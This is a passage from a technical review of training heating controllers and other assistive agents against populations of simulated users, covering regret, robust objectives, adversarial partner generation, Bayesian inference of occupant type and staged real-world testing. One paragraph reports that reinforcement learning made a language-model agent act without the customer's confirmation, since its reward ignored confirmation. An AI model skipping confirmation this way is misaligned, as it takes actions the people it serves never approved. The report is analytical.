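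A heating designer can instead use regret to group occupants into types, because an occupant cannot play with a copy of itself. The designer trains a controller for each of two occupants, swaps the controllers, and counts the occupants as one type if neither swap causes much regret. For the patient and quick occupants, the swaps cause regrets of 1.15 and 1.70, so these occupants belong to different types. Two occupants with different timetables might belong to the same type if the same temperature setbacks suit both.

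The designer also has to set aside some real households for testing before fitting the clusters, the distribution or the generative model. Otherwise, the controller trains with approximations of the households later used to test it.

Simulated occupants generated from one formula all lack the behaviours it leaves out, even when they belong to different types, so at least one test group should come from another method. For example, a designer could train a controller on occupants simulated with a logistic curve and test it on occupants simulated by a language model, after checking both groups against thermostat records. If the controller does well with new occupants of the types it trained on but badly with the language-model group, drawing more occupants from the curve will not help. The designer first has to find out which behaviour the curve leaves out and whether real households show it.

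## Training one controller across the population

To train one controller for many people, the training program repeats three steps:

1. Draw a simulated user from the population.
2. Run an episode, such as one evening, with the controller and that user.
3. Update the controller so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

The controller has no input that identifies the user. It responds only to what it observes, such as the temperature and the time, so it learns one policy for everyone. The patient and quick occupants therefore get the same setback, and the designer has to decide how to weigh a loss for one against a gain for the other.

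### Four ways to score a compromise

Let J(π, h) be the expected return of controller π with user h. Let J*(h) be the best return any controller can get with that user, and w(h) the user's share of the population. Designers commonly use four objectives:

- Average return: maximize the sum over h of w(h) × J(π, h).
- Worst-case return: maximize the minimum over h of J(π, h).
- Worst-fraction return: maximize the average of J(π, h) over the fraction α of users with the lowest returns.
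- Largest regret: minimize the maximum over h of J*(h) − J(π, h).

The plain loop maximizes the average return if it draws each user in proportion to their share of the population. To maximize the worst-case return, the program has to concentrate on whichever user currently has the lowest return. To minimize regret, it also needs an estimate of J*(h), which can require training a separate controller for every user.

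With the returns of the patient and quick occupants, the objectives give:

| Setback | Average, equal shares | Average, 80% patient | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.775 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 2 °C | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 °C | 0.50 | 1.40 | −1.00 | 1.70 |

When patient and quick occupants are equally common, a controller trained on the average chooses 2 °C, and one trained on the worst case chooses 1 °C. Minimizing the largest regret also gives 2 °C, with a regret of 0.40 points for the patient occupant and 0.30 for the quick one.

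If 80% of occupants are patient, a 3 °C setback gives the best average return. Compared with 2 °C, each patient occupant gains 0.40 points and each quick occupant loses 1.40, for a net gain of only 0.04 per household. Each quick occupant then has a return of −1.00, which is worse than with no setback. Since 3 °C has the higher average only when more than about 78% of occupants are patient, a designer who knows only that the share is between 75% and 80% cannot choose between the two setbacks by average return. The worst case and the largest regret don't depend on the shares.

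The worst-fraction objective lies between the average and the worst case, and equals the ordinary average when α = 1. In the 80% population, the worst fifth consists entirely of quick occupants, so α = 0.2 leads to 1 °C. With α = 0.5, the worst half also includes some patient occupants, and 2 °C is best, at 1.12 points compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for the other two settings.

Training on the worst evenings instead of the worst users gives a different result. At 3 °C, patient occupants override on 20% of evenings and quick ones on 80%. With four times as many patient occupants as quick ones, each type accounts for half of all overrides. Half of the evenings kept for training would therefore come from patient occupants who happened to override that night.

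The choice of objective determines which households get a setback that suits them poorly. With a 1 °C setback, patient households save less than they could, and with a 3 °C setback, impatient ones get cold. An electricity supplier paid for total savings has a reason to prefer optimizing the average, while a landlord who has to answer every complaint may prefer optimizing the worst case. Better simulation can make the estimates more accurate, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh one household's comfort against another's savings.

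The stricter objectives also depend more on whom the population includes. An occupant who overrides everything makes the worst case identical for all three setbacks but does not affect the largest regret. Adding an occupant who always accepts 1 °C and always overrides anything larger, however, raises the largest regret at 2 °C from 0.40 to 3, which moves the choice to 1 °C. Such a person affects the average only in proportion to their share of the population. A designer who minimizes the largest regret therefore has to check that even the rarest simulated occupant is realistic.

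### Average-return training with real users

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, tested the plain loop on assistants that help people find a restaurant. They used four simulated customers, two with hand-written rules and two with neural networks. They trained one assistant with each, and another, which they call MUST-uniform, with all four drawn equally often. They then tested every assistant with seven simulators, three of them kept out of training, and with people:

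| Training | Success with own simulator | Average over seven simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 81.4% | 76% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 91.7% | 84% |
| Recurrent neural network | 99.0% | 63.6% | 34% |
| GPT | 82.0% | 76.6% | 58% |
| One simulator fitted to merged dialogues | – | 90.0% | 90% |
| All four, equal draws | – | 92.4% | 92% |
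| All four, adaptive draws | – | 92.9% | 92% |

The assistant that scored best on its own simulator did by far the worst with people, succeeding in 34% of conversations. Training with all four simulators protected the designer from relying on that simulator alone. There is weaker evidence that training with all four beats training with the best single simulator. Five people each held ten conversations with every assistant, so the success rates of 92% and 84% represent 46 and 42 successes out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

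The three held-out simulators were fairly similar to the training ones. One had the same rules as two of the training simulators and differed only in how it produced sentences. The other two used the same kind of neural network as a third training simulator. The test with people is therefore better evidence that the training generalized.

Training one policy for the whole population worked less well with a ride-hailing company's drivers. In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) trained recommendation policies to maximise average return across 15 simulators of drivers, then compared the policies in a seven-day live test. A single fixed policy for all drivers produced a gain of 0.1%, compared with 6.9% for a policy that inferred from each driver's behaviour how that driver responds.

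The two results probably differ because the tasks required different amounts of compromise. In the restaurant task, nearly the same procedure works for everyone, which is to find out the area, the food and the price, then search. The assistant with equal draws was never more than 1.5 percentage points below the specialist for any of the four training simulators. If drivers need different recommendations, a single policy has to compromise between them, as the 2 °C setback does. Heating seems closer to the drivers' case when households differ in patience, but it may be closer to the restaurant case when a timetable changes.

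### Choosing users as training goes on

Equal draws spend many episodes on users the controller already handles well. In their adaptive version, Liu and colleagues first drew the four simulators equally for 40,000 steps, then adjusted the chances. The chance of drawing simulator j is proportional to

1 / (sⱼ + bⱼ − τ × s_min)

Here sⱼ is the assistant's current success rate with that simulator, s_min is the lowest such rate, and τ controls how strongly the draws favour difficult simulators. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.6, τ is 0.5 and bⱼ is negligible, the program draws the more difficult simulator two thirds of the time.

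The term bⱼ is larger for simulators that the program has rarely drawn. Liu and colleagues include it so that the assistant does not forget how to deal with these simulators, but in this formula a larger bⱼ makes a draw less likely. The mistake probably did little harm, because bⱼ is small after thousands of conversations with each simulator. The program drew the most difficult simulator 45% of the time, and the assistant learned faster than the one trained with equal draws but did no better with people.

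In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) chose the kitchen as well as the partner in the cooking game Overcooked. A curriculum is an order of training tasks that follows the learner's progress. They generated 6,000 small kitchens and checked that a cook could reach everything needed. The controller's partners were frozen copies of itself from earlier in training. For each partner, the program stored up to 1,000 kitchens where the pair had scored lowest, and it favoured the partner whose list contained the lowest score. It then mostly replayed the low-scoring kitchens, giving some extra weight to those it had not used recently.

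Twenty students then played with this controller and three others in five new kitchens. It had the highest average score in all but the most difficult kitchen. The students also ranked it the most collaborative partner overall, although their preferences were divided in that kitchen.

You et al. found that choosing by low return worked better than choosing by high regret in all five kitchens with a simulated human partner, and concluded that regret does not suit cooperative tasks. Chaudhary et al. found the opposite when their search for low-scoring partners kept producing cooks who stood still.

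The groups disagree partly because they estimated regret differently. You and colleagues used the amount by which the controller's return exceeded its predicted return. If the controller always fails in some kitchen and has learned to predict that failure, this estimate is close to zero, even if a better controller would do well there. One method that used this estimate gradually filled its list with easy kitchens. Chaudhary and colleagues' estimate uses the score the partner gets when paired with a copy of itself, which can remain high even when the controller keeps failing.

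The partners also differed, because You et al. used earlier versions of a controller. These partners were trying to cook, in kitchens where cooking was possible, so a low score usually meant there was something to learn. You et al. still warn that choosing pairs with low returns can select ones too difficult to learn from. In heating, occupants who override every setback would be an example.

### An opponent limited to plausible partners

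A program that searches for difficult partners during training is called an adversary. Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, puts one in the training loop:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, and let the adversary, a small neural network, change it.
2. Feed the new list to the generative model, which turns it into a cook.
3. Let this cook play one game with a copy of itself and one with the controller.
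4. Update the adversary to increase the difference between the two scores, and update the controller to raise its own score with the cook.

The generative model stays frozen because an adversary that could change the cook's behaviour directly might create a cook that only looks cooperative. Such a cook might start with a secret sequence of moves, work well with a copy of itself that makes the same moves, and sabotage everyone else. Its estimated regret would be very high, but the controller would learn nothing useful about people from it. A penalty also discourages the adversary from moving far from the model's usual range.

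When the adversary chose simply for low scores instead, the resulting controller did worse with a simulated human partner.

The human study found a 38% improvement in the more complex kitchen. Each of the 40 participants played one game with each of six controllers, in random order, which gives about 20 games per controller in each kitchen. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which is hard to explain with so few games unless the tests treated many measurements from each game as independent. The improvement may well be real, but the p-values overstate how strong the evidence is.

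For heating, the equivalent would be to fit a generative model to thermostat records from patient and impatient households, then have the adversary choose the occupant before each simulated evening.

### Hard weather in a simulated building

*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to a simulated five-zone building, varying the weather instead of the people. The controller set the heating and cooling setpoints every hour, and the occupants could not override it. Its reward fell as electricity use rose. When the building was occupied and Fanger's predicted percentage of dissatisfied people exceeded 20%, the reward also fell as that percentage rose.

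Their method, ActivePLR, looks for weather in which the controller is unsure what return to expect. It makes the same prediction several times, each time switching off a random part of the neural network, and measures how much the predictions vary. It then adjusts the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunlight to increase

uncertainty − γ × distance from normal weather

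where γ is here a weight, not the discount factor. The second term keeps the search near the weather the controller will usually meet. The program also stores earlier weather settings and replays those where the controller's predictions were least accurate.

Jang and colleagues tested the controllers in normal Arizona weather and five invented extremes, including a hot drought, a humid heatwave and a cold snap. They also trained controllers on random weather within fixed limits, a common method called domain randomization. In normal weather, controllers with ordinary training scored 8% better than those trained with domain randomization. They also scored better in the extremes, where the randomized controllers did only about as well as a set of hand-written rules. The random settings were probably too unrealistic for the controllers to learn anything useful from them.

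Compared with ordinary training, ActivePLR scored 9% better in normal weather and 3% better on average over all six conditions, and it reduced the number of uncomfortable days by 15%. When the researchers ran the simulator at fifteen-minute steps instead of hourly ones, to stand in for a real building, ActivePLR's score fell by 3.1%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary training. This test checks the controller against small errors in the building's physics but does not show how people would respond.

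The search traces the controller's uncertainty back to variables the controller observes, such as the five weather variables, so it would not work unchanged for occupants' traits. The controller does not observe an occupant's patience, for example, so its predictions stay the same when the designer makes the simulated occupant less patient. For occupants, the designer would have to compare returns from actual episodes, as in GOAT, or give the part of the program that predicts returns access to the occupant's traits during training.

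### Training with users who leave things unsaid

All these methods follow the usual advice to train the controller under the conditions it will meet later. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a case where this did not work.

Language-model agents were trained to handle retail requests and bookings for a simulated customer. The "strong" user's messages arrived in full. For the "weak" user, each sentence after the opening message had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with an "inaudible" marker. The weak user did not know that anything was missing, so both users had the same task, knowledge and goals.

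The training algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations on the same task, compares each one's final score with the group's average, and gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model this way. The cross-evaluation gives the percentage of tasks completed, with weak users at the 40% setting:

| Agent and test | Strong-trained, strong user | Strong-trained, weak user | Weak-trained, strong user | Weak-trained, weak user |
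|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, retail | 53.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 39.2 |
| Larger, bookings | 85.5 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Smaller, retail | 40.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| Smaller, bookings | 74.9 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 62.1 |

Weak users made every agent less successful, and training with them did not reliably help. The largest gain, 5.6 points for the smaller agent in retail, was within the noise. Mixing strong and weak users, or gradually increasing the number of missing sentences, improved the larger agent by at most about 3 points. Three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points.

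This conclusion is firmer for the larger agent than for the smaller one, where it depends on the training settings. In a later comparison with different settings, the smaller agent trained using GRPO with weak users reached 72.0% on bookings, well above the 63.7% in the table for the agent trained with strong users. Bao and colleagues report no GRPO agent trained with strong users under the new settings, so it is unclear whether the weak users or the settings caused the difference.

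Telling the agent to ask for missing information did not help either. On bookings, it asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success hardly changed. The researchers also copied 150 unfinished conversations at points where a detail seemed to have been lost and continued each in several ways. Restoring the customer's reply raised the average score by 11 points. Asking once at that point recovered 41% of this gain, and asking whenever something was missing recovered 12%. After correcting an error in how they had selected the conversations, they lowered the figure for asking once to 25%.

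Training with strong users also made the larger agent more likely to act without confirmation. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was missing, the agent went ahead 18% of the time before training and 78% after. The reward depended only on whether the final database was correct, so an agent that skipped confirmation lost no reward as long as its customers always agreed.

### Giving credit to the right turn

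Bao and colleagues improved the results by changing how training assigns credit. Before every action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing and what its recent tool calls returned. Their method, STAGPO, uses this note to find turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. It then adds a second comparison to the usual one:

credit = (R − average R for the task) / σ + (G − average G in that situation) / σ

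R is the conversation's final score and σ is the spread of scores on the task. G is R × 0.95ᵏ, where k is the number of turns remaining, so success in fewer turns counts for more.

Suppose that in several conversations the agent has learned the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two of them, it asks for the day and later books successfully. In another, it books without asking and fails. In Bao and colleagues' worked example, GRPO gives every turn of the failed conversation a credit of −1, while STAGPO gives the premature booking −2.09. Training can then discourage that booking more strongly than the sensible turns before it.

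After training with weak users, STAGPO reached 76.8% with the smaller agent and 81.5% with the larger one on bookings with weak users, compared with 72.0% and 74.8% for GRPO. The note was useful only for grouping turns. When the smaller agent wrote the same notes but trained with ordinary GRPO, it reached 60.1%. Rewarding the agent for accurate notes had not helped in earlier experiments.

Most of the improvement did not require weak users in training. STAGPO agents trained only with strong users completed 72.9% and 80.8% of bookings with weak users, 9.2 and 6.2 points more than GRPO agents trained the same way. Training with weak users instead added another 3.9 and 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence from retail is less clear. All the users were simulated, and they inserted a marker where they left something out, which real people don't do.

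The usual advice therefore holds only if the controller can learn from the difficult episodes what to do differently. In the heating example it can, because large setbacks score badly when the quick occupant overrides them. The itch-scratching robot also improved when RIGID's harmful simulated people made up 15% of its training. A missing sentence is harder to learn from, because it removes information the agent needs and the final score does not show which of perhaps sixteen turns went wrong.

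Heating controllers may have the same difficulty if they receive one score for a whole evening. Suppose a controller starts a setback at 6 pm and a further one at 8 pm, and the occupant overrides it at 9 pm. Blaming both decisions equally would make the controller more cautious all evening. The program could instead compare simulated evenings that had reached the same room temperature at 8 pm after equally long setbacks, and check whether those with the second setback ended worse. None of these studies has tested this with occupants, but it would take little work to try in a simulator before adding more difficult people to the population.

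### What broader training costs

The most direct drawback of a shared controller is worse performance with easy users. A manufacturer that uses a 1 °C setback to protect quick occupants loses more than half of the return available from patient ones. This loss can be close to zero when one procedure suits everybody, as with the restaurant assistants, so a designer should measure it by comparing the shared controller with specialists for a few types of user.

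Training also takes longer, because differences between users add noise and the best compromise may be only slightly better than the second best. With only patient occupants, it takes about 130 simulated evenings with each setback to distinguish the average return of 3 °C from that of 2 °C at 95% confidence. When 80% of occupants are patient, the averages are 1.40 and 1.36, and distinguishing them takes about 18,000 evenings with each. Choosing the wrong setback would change the average by only 0.04 points, but it would change the quick occupants' return by 1.40 points.

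Searching for difficult users takes more computation. GOAT requires two games for each generated cook, and Chaudhary and colleagues' main experiments took about 3,600 GPU hours, although a single controller took about a day.

None of this protects the controller from people outside the population. A controller that has learned to choose 2 °C for patient and quick occupants will lose two points every evening with someone who accepts only 1 °C, however long it trained. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found errors common to all 15 of their simulated driver populations, and a policy that does well with all 15 can still depend on one of those errors.

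## Letting the controller infer which person it has

When patient and quick occupants are equally common, the best single setback is 2 °C, which averages 1.00 points per event. A controller given the occupant's type would use 3 °C for the patient occupant and 1 °C for the quick one, and would average (2.00 + 0.70) / 2 = 1.35. The single setback therefore loses about a quarter of the available return. The controller can recover part of this loss by inferring the occupant's type from their behaviour.

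### Updating the odds after each event

Suppose the controller starts with even odds and chooses 2 °C. A patient occupant overrides that setback 10% of the time and a quick one 40%. After an override, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the occupant is patient:

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.20

If p is this probability, setbacks of 1, 2 and 3 °C have expected returns of 0.70 + 0.15p, 0.40 + 1.20p and −1.00 + 3.00p. At p = 0.20 the expected returns are 0.73, 0.64 and −0.40, so the controller switches to a 1 °C setback.

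An event without an override is weaker evidence, because both types usually leave a 2 °C setback alone:

| Quiet events at 2 °C | Probability of a patient occupant | Return at 1 °C | At 2 °C | At 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.51 |

A 3 °C setback becomes the best choice when the probability passes 0.78, which takes four quiet events.

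This calculation maximises the return of the next event and ignores the value of learning. If the occupant overrides the first event, the controller moves to 1 °C, where the two types are hard to tell apart because they override 5% and 10% of the time. It tries 2 °C again only after nine events in a row without an override. This happens with one patient occupant in ten. Averaged over both types, the return rises only from 1.00 in the first event to 1.02 in the third.

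### What faster learning costs the occupant

The two types differ most at 3 °C, so a controller could learn faster by using that setback for the first three events, regardless of the results. Each of these events has an expected return of 0.50, so together they return 1.50 points less than staying at 2 °C would. The controller then has enough information to average 1.20 per event, which makes up the loss within eight more events. A winter with 25 events, as in the Quebec simulations, leaves plenty of time for that.

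The tests are hard on the quick occupant, whose average return is −1.00 in each one. As a simple safeguard, the controller can stop testing at the first override. This lowers the later average return only from 1.20 to 1.15, and the quick occupant goes through an average of 1.24 tests instead of three. The designer can also run tests only on mild evenings and set a minimum temperature.

Asking the household causes no discomfort. If people describe their patience correctly 70% of the time, an answer of "patient" raises the probability that they are patient from 0.50 to 0.70, about as much as two quiet events at 2 °C. The controller should still treat the answer as evidence, not fact, because the residents of the Indiana house complained at the temperature they had asked for.

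### Controllers with a memory

Real households do not fall into two types with known override rates, so designers usually let a neural network learn to make the inference. The simplest way is to give the controller a memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next. Training across a population teaches the network to store whatever helps it earn more reward later, so designers don't have to specify which traits matter.

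This approach works only if the simulated occupant stays the same for many evenings and the controller's memory carries over from one evening to the next. If the training program draws a new occupant every evening, anything the controller learns about Monday's occupant is useless on Tuesday, so training does not reward it for learning about them. With longer episodes, the controller can also learn to test the occupant early, when the later benefit outweighs the immediate drawbacks of the test.

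Inferring each driver's responses clearly beat a fixed policy in the ride-hailing trial, which involved real drivers. Most of the other evidence comes from simulated people.

### PALM's learned code for a person

A network that learns only from reward may store very little about the person. PALM, a method that He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) present in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, also trains it to predict what the person will do next. The main task is itch-scratching, as in the RIGID experiments. An encoder reads the last four time steps, including the person's movements, and compresses them into a code of four numbers. A decoder then predicts the person's next movement from the code. Training minimises

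(predicted movement − actual movement)² + c × KL(code ‖ normal distribution)

where c weights the second term, which keeps similar people close together in the space of codes. The robot's policy receives the code along with its usual observations, and all the parts train together. GAMMA uses a similar code to generate partners for training, whereas PALM uses one to recognise the partner it has.

Predicting movements lets the robot adapt to a new user without observing its reward, which depends on the unknown location of the itch. The robot can record the person's movements over a few interactions and train the encoder and decoder a little further on these recordings, while the policy stays fixed.

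The researchers tested PALM with simulated people whose hidden traits lay outside the training range. For the itch task, they trained with itches in three of four areas of the arms and tested with itches in the fourth. In a simpler task, the robot pushed a person towards a hidden target. They compared PALM with a recurrent network that had a memory but no separate code, and scaled the scores by the reward of an ideal "oracle" robot:

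| Task | Familiar people: PALM | Familiar: memory only | Unfamiliar people: PALM | Unfamiliar: memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arms | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

PALM had the higher average with unfamiliar people in every task, although the margins of error overlap for the hidden target. But it always scored lower with them than with familiar people, and in the hardest task it earned only a quarter of the oracle's reward.

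Another method in the comparison, RMA, first trains the policy with the simulated person's true traits as an input, then trains a second network to estimate those traits from recent history. It did worse with unfamiliar people. The researchers suspect that labels such as the coordinates of an itch carry little information about how a person behaves. For heating, this would be a reason to build the code from predicted overrides rather than from a label such as "patience: 52 minutes".

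They also warn that PALM works best near its training population and has no safe policy to fall back on, which is consistent with its poor robustness score in the RIGID experiments. A heating version would also need a much longer history for its encoder, because an occupant may not touch the thermostat for weeks, while the person in PALM's tasks moves an arm at every step. Small temperature setbacks would prompt so few responses that the encoder would have almost nothing to predict.

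### Meta-learning and the Berkeley office experiment

Instead of storing what it learns in a code, a controller can change its own weights for each new person. Ordinary training is too slow for that, so meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a few updates are enough. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the program starts from weights θ, practises briefly with simulated person i, and obtains personal weights θᵢ. With a single update, this is

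θᵢ = θ − α × ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the negative of the return with that person and ∇Lᵢ is its gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. The program then adjusts θ to minimise the sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ) over all the people. It therefore judges the starting weights by how well the controller does after practising, not before.

Jang, Spangher and colleagues (2021), in *Using Meta Reinforcement Learning to Bridge the Gap between Simulation and Experiment*, applied this to a controller that sets hourly energy prices in an office. Workers compete in a "social game" and earn points for using less energy when it is expensive. The researchers trained the starting weights with simple simulated workers, whose energy use followed one of three formulas. They then let the controller adapt for 100 simulated days to a more complex worker, who responds to the most expensive hours by cutting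 some energy use and moving some to cheaper hours.

By the end, energy cost about 40% less than with a controller that had started from random weights. After fewer than two simulated days, the meta-trained controller did better than the other did after 100. The comparison favours meta-learning, however, because the other controller had no earlier training in simulation. A controller with ordinary training on the same simple workers might have done nearly as well. Such a quick lead also suggests that the meta-trained controller's starting policy already suited the new workers, leaving little to learn about them.

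The simulation was preparation for an experiment with real office workers. *Testing RL with Planning for Demand Response in an Energy Social Game* (Spangher, Bouyamourn and colleagues, 2020) had outlined the experiment, and Jang and colleagues still described it as a proposal a year later. A later Berkeley dissertation on the project, *Developing and Deploying Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Techniques with Applications in Energy Systems*, also describes it only as a plan. The two experiments the dissertation reports from the same office tested displays of energy use and how long savings lasted after an experiment ended. The group does not appear to have published results from testing the learned price-setter on people, so the planned experiment probably never took place.

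Chen, Meng and Zhang's heating system also combines meta-learning with learning from recorded data, so that the controller needs less feedback from each new occupant, according to Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*.

### Learning a preference from the thermostat

A controller can also learn one household's preferred temperature directly, without a simulated population. *A comfort-based approach to smart heating and air conditioning* (Auffenberg, Snow and colleagues) uses a Bayesian network that adapts to a user's feedback. Algorithms that learn from unprompted overrides can find a simulated occupant's preference quickly and with little exploration. How much energy these algorithms save depends on the temperature the occupant prefers and how erratically the occupant uses the thermostat.

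BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes how a team in Ottawa tested this with real occupants in an academic building. The controller made small changes to the setpoint and used a multi-armed bandit to choose among temperatures. It counted a win when it used less energy and nobody reacted, and a loss when somebody overrode it. One zone, whose occupants accepted slightly cooler rooms in winter, saved up to 12.7% of its energy, while another kept its warmer temperature. The 12.7% is not a typical saving, because the company, which co-authored the research, quotes the result from its best zone.

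Simulations show that such feedback is hard to learn from. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, Korkusuz (2024) trained a controller with one simulated office worker, who complained at random but more often when Fanger's predicted mean vote was far from neutral. The controller lost one point of reward for each complaint. After a simulated year it held the room at about 25 °C, although this worker's ideal was 20 to 22 °C. A controller whose reward was the predicted vote itself settled at about 21 °C.

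Korkusuz points out that the controller could not tell from a complaint whether the worker was too hot or too cold, or by how much. Complaints were also nearly as common in a perfect room. With the default settings for this worker, the formula gives about 2.6 complaints a day at a neutral vote and 3.1 at a vote of 0.6, a difference that random variation easily hides. A version of the worker who never complained at neutral gave an even worse result, about 28 °C. Real thermostats record whether someone turned the heating up or down, and a designer should use that information.

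Liang, Say and colleagues did include the direction. Their controller switches the heating or cooling on or off every fifteen minutes and remembers the overrides of the last four hours. A simulated occupant who prefers 22 °C overrides a wrong decision with probability

((room temperature − 22) / 3)²

up to a maximum of 1. The occupancy pattern came from a real home, but nobody lived with the controller. Averaged over all their settings, the room was more than 3 °C from the preferred temperature during 10.2% of occupied time, compared with 3.1% for a simple rule that ran the system whenever someone was home. The researchers write that their method saved money while maintaining or improving comfort, but those figures show less comfort than the simple rule gave.

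The experiment does not test whether the controller can recognise a new person. Every occupant in training and testing preferred 22 °C, so the controller could learn that temperature once and use it for everyone. Its memory also covered only four hours, so it could not use one evening's overrides to choose the temperature for the next.

### What an override or a quiet evening means

All these controllers treat an override as a sign of discomfort, but people also override before going out, to save money or because they misunderstand the heating. Alan, Shann and colleagues found that 30 UK households who used smart thermostats for a month formed different ideas of what the devices did and used them in different ways. A designer can help the controller distinguish these reasons by recording the direction and time of each override, along with the price and room temperature, and by offering an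 optional button for giving the reason. For example, the controller should not treat turning the heating down during a setback as impatience with the cold.

Silence is harder to interpret, because the occupant may be out. Suppose a quick occupant is out half the evenings and the controller assumes that someone is always home. The occupant then overrides only 20% of 2 °C setbacks. The evidence from quiet evenings slightly outweighs the evidence from overrides, and the same happens at 1 and 3 °C. Over time the controller treats this person as patient and chooses 3 °C, which they override on 80% of the evenings they spend at home. The safeguard is to ignore quiet evenings unless a sensor shows that someone was home. Liang and colleagues apply this rule when they give their heating controller a small reward for silence.

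An occupant who is at home but has given up on the thermostat looks the same to the controller as one who is comfortable, and a controller rewarded for silence gains nothing by distinguishing them. Liang and colleagues tested their controller with occupants who responded less often and found that its total cost fell slightly, because fewer complaints meant a lower penalty. Their test was also mild, since even the least responsive occupants had a 50% chance of overriding at each fifteen-minute step when they were very uncomfortable, or 94% within an hour if the controller kept making the wrong choice. People who have given up would not override at all. To find them, the designer has to pick evenings without overrides at random, ask a few occupants how they feel, and use the answers to check how often silence means comfort.

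### An occupant who fits neither type

Bayes' rule can only divide the probability among the occupant types in the controller's model. For example, an occupant might always accept a 2 °C setback and always override a 3 °C one. After four events without an override, the probability that this occupant is patient is high enough for the controller to try 3 °C. The override lowers that probability to 0.56 and the controller returns to 2 °C, but after three more events without an override it tries 3 °C again. Over the first 18 events, the occupant overrides four times and the controller earns 20 points, whereas staying at 2 °C would have earned 36. More events do not solve the problem, because the same cycle keeps repeating.

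The controller could detect that neither type fits. A patient occupant would override four 3 °C setbacks in a row only once in 625 times, and a quick one would leave fourteen 2 °C setbacks alone only once in about 1,300. The controller can be designed to check how well its best-fitting type predicts recent events. If the fit is poor, it should stop inferring types and use the largest setback this household has reliably accepted. The same check would suit a learned code, because an unfamiliar person also receives a code and the policy acts on it as usual. PALM's further training on a new user can improve the code, but the controller needs a safe policy in the meantime.

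### Shared thermostats and changing tastes

A household may contain both types. If the patient occupant is home alone on half of the evenings and the quick one on the other half, a single estimate will shift back and forth between them and often be wrong for whoever is there. A controller that could detect who was home could choose 3 °C on one person's evenings and 1 °C on the other's, and average 1.35 again. Phones can supply that information if the residents agree, and the day of the week may be a rough substitute. When both are home, the designer has to decide whose comfort to prioritize, and the cautious choice is the smaller setback.

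Following each person is impractical in a large office. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* uses about 19 months of complaints from a large open-plan office to estimate the best shared setting. Its scenarios include both constant and changing occupant preferences.

Any controller that never discounts old observations has trouble when its occupant changes. At 3 °C, one override cancels the evidence from exactly one quiet event. If a patient occupant leaves the first four setbacks of 2 °C alone, then ten of 3 °C, and then falls ill and becomes impatient, the controller stops choosing 3 °C only after eleven overrides in a row.

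The remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose the designer assumes a 2% chance before each event that the occupant has changed type. The probability that the occupant is patient then never starts an event above 0.98, and two overrides in a row are enough to return the controller to 2 °C setbacks. A patient occupant will also override two 3 °C setbacks in a row 4% of the time, so the controller will sometimes return to 2 °C unnecessarily. Discounting old evidence faster makes this more common, while discounting it more slowly leaves people cold for longer after their type changes.

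## Testing with real people and in occupied buildings

A designer can find many of a controller's faults before it changes the temperature in anyone's home. It makes sense to begin with tests that disturb nobody and to move on only when the controller passes:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulated users | Dependence on the user types in training | A better return than the fallback with every held-out type |
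| Recorded data | Wrong predictions for new households | Accurate override rates in held-out homes, for setbacks the records contain |
| Advice without action | Missing inputs, bad sensors, impossible commands | Several weeks of live data with no proposal outside the safety limits |
| A few volunteers | Reactions to setbacks that no record contains | No failure, by a definition fixed in advance, and a fallback that works every time |
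| Comparison with ordinary control | Whether the controller improves on what it replaces | Savings larger than the margin of error, with acceptable comfort |

The designer should fix the exact thresholds before each test, because it is tempting to relax them once the results are in.

The first stage is a cross-evaluation that holds out whole types of user. In the running example, a fallback that never lowers the temperature scores zero. A controller that always chooses a 3 °C setback fails because its average with the quick occupant is −1.00, which is below the fallback's score, while one that always chooses 2 °C passes with averages of 1.60 and 0.40.

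*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compares three learning controllers using personalised models of each participant's thermal preferences. The choice of controller affected temperature regulation much more than the choice of inputs to the comfort models did. An accurate comfort model is therefore not enough in the second stage, and a designer has to test the controller and the comfort model together.

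In the third stage, the controller receives live data from a home and records what it would do, while the old thermostat stays in control. This cannot show how residents would react, but it quickly exposes practical problems. In a house in Madrid, for example, engineers found that two measurements their controller had used in simulation were unavailable, so they had to retrain it.

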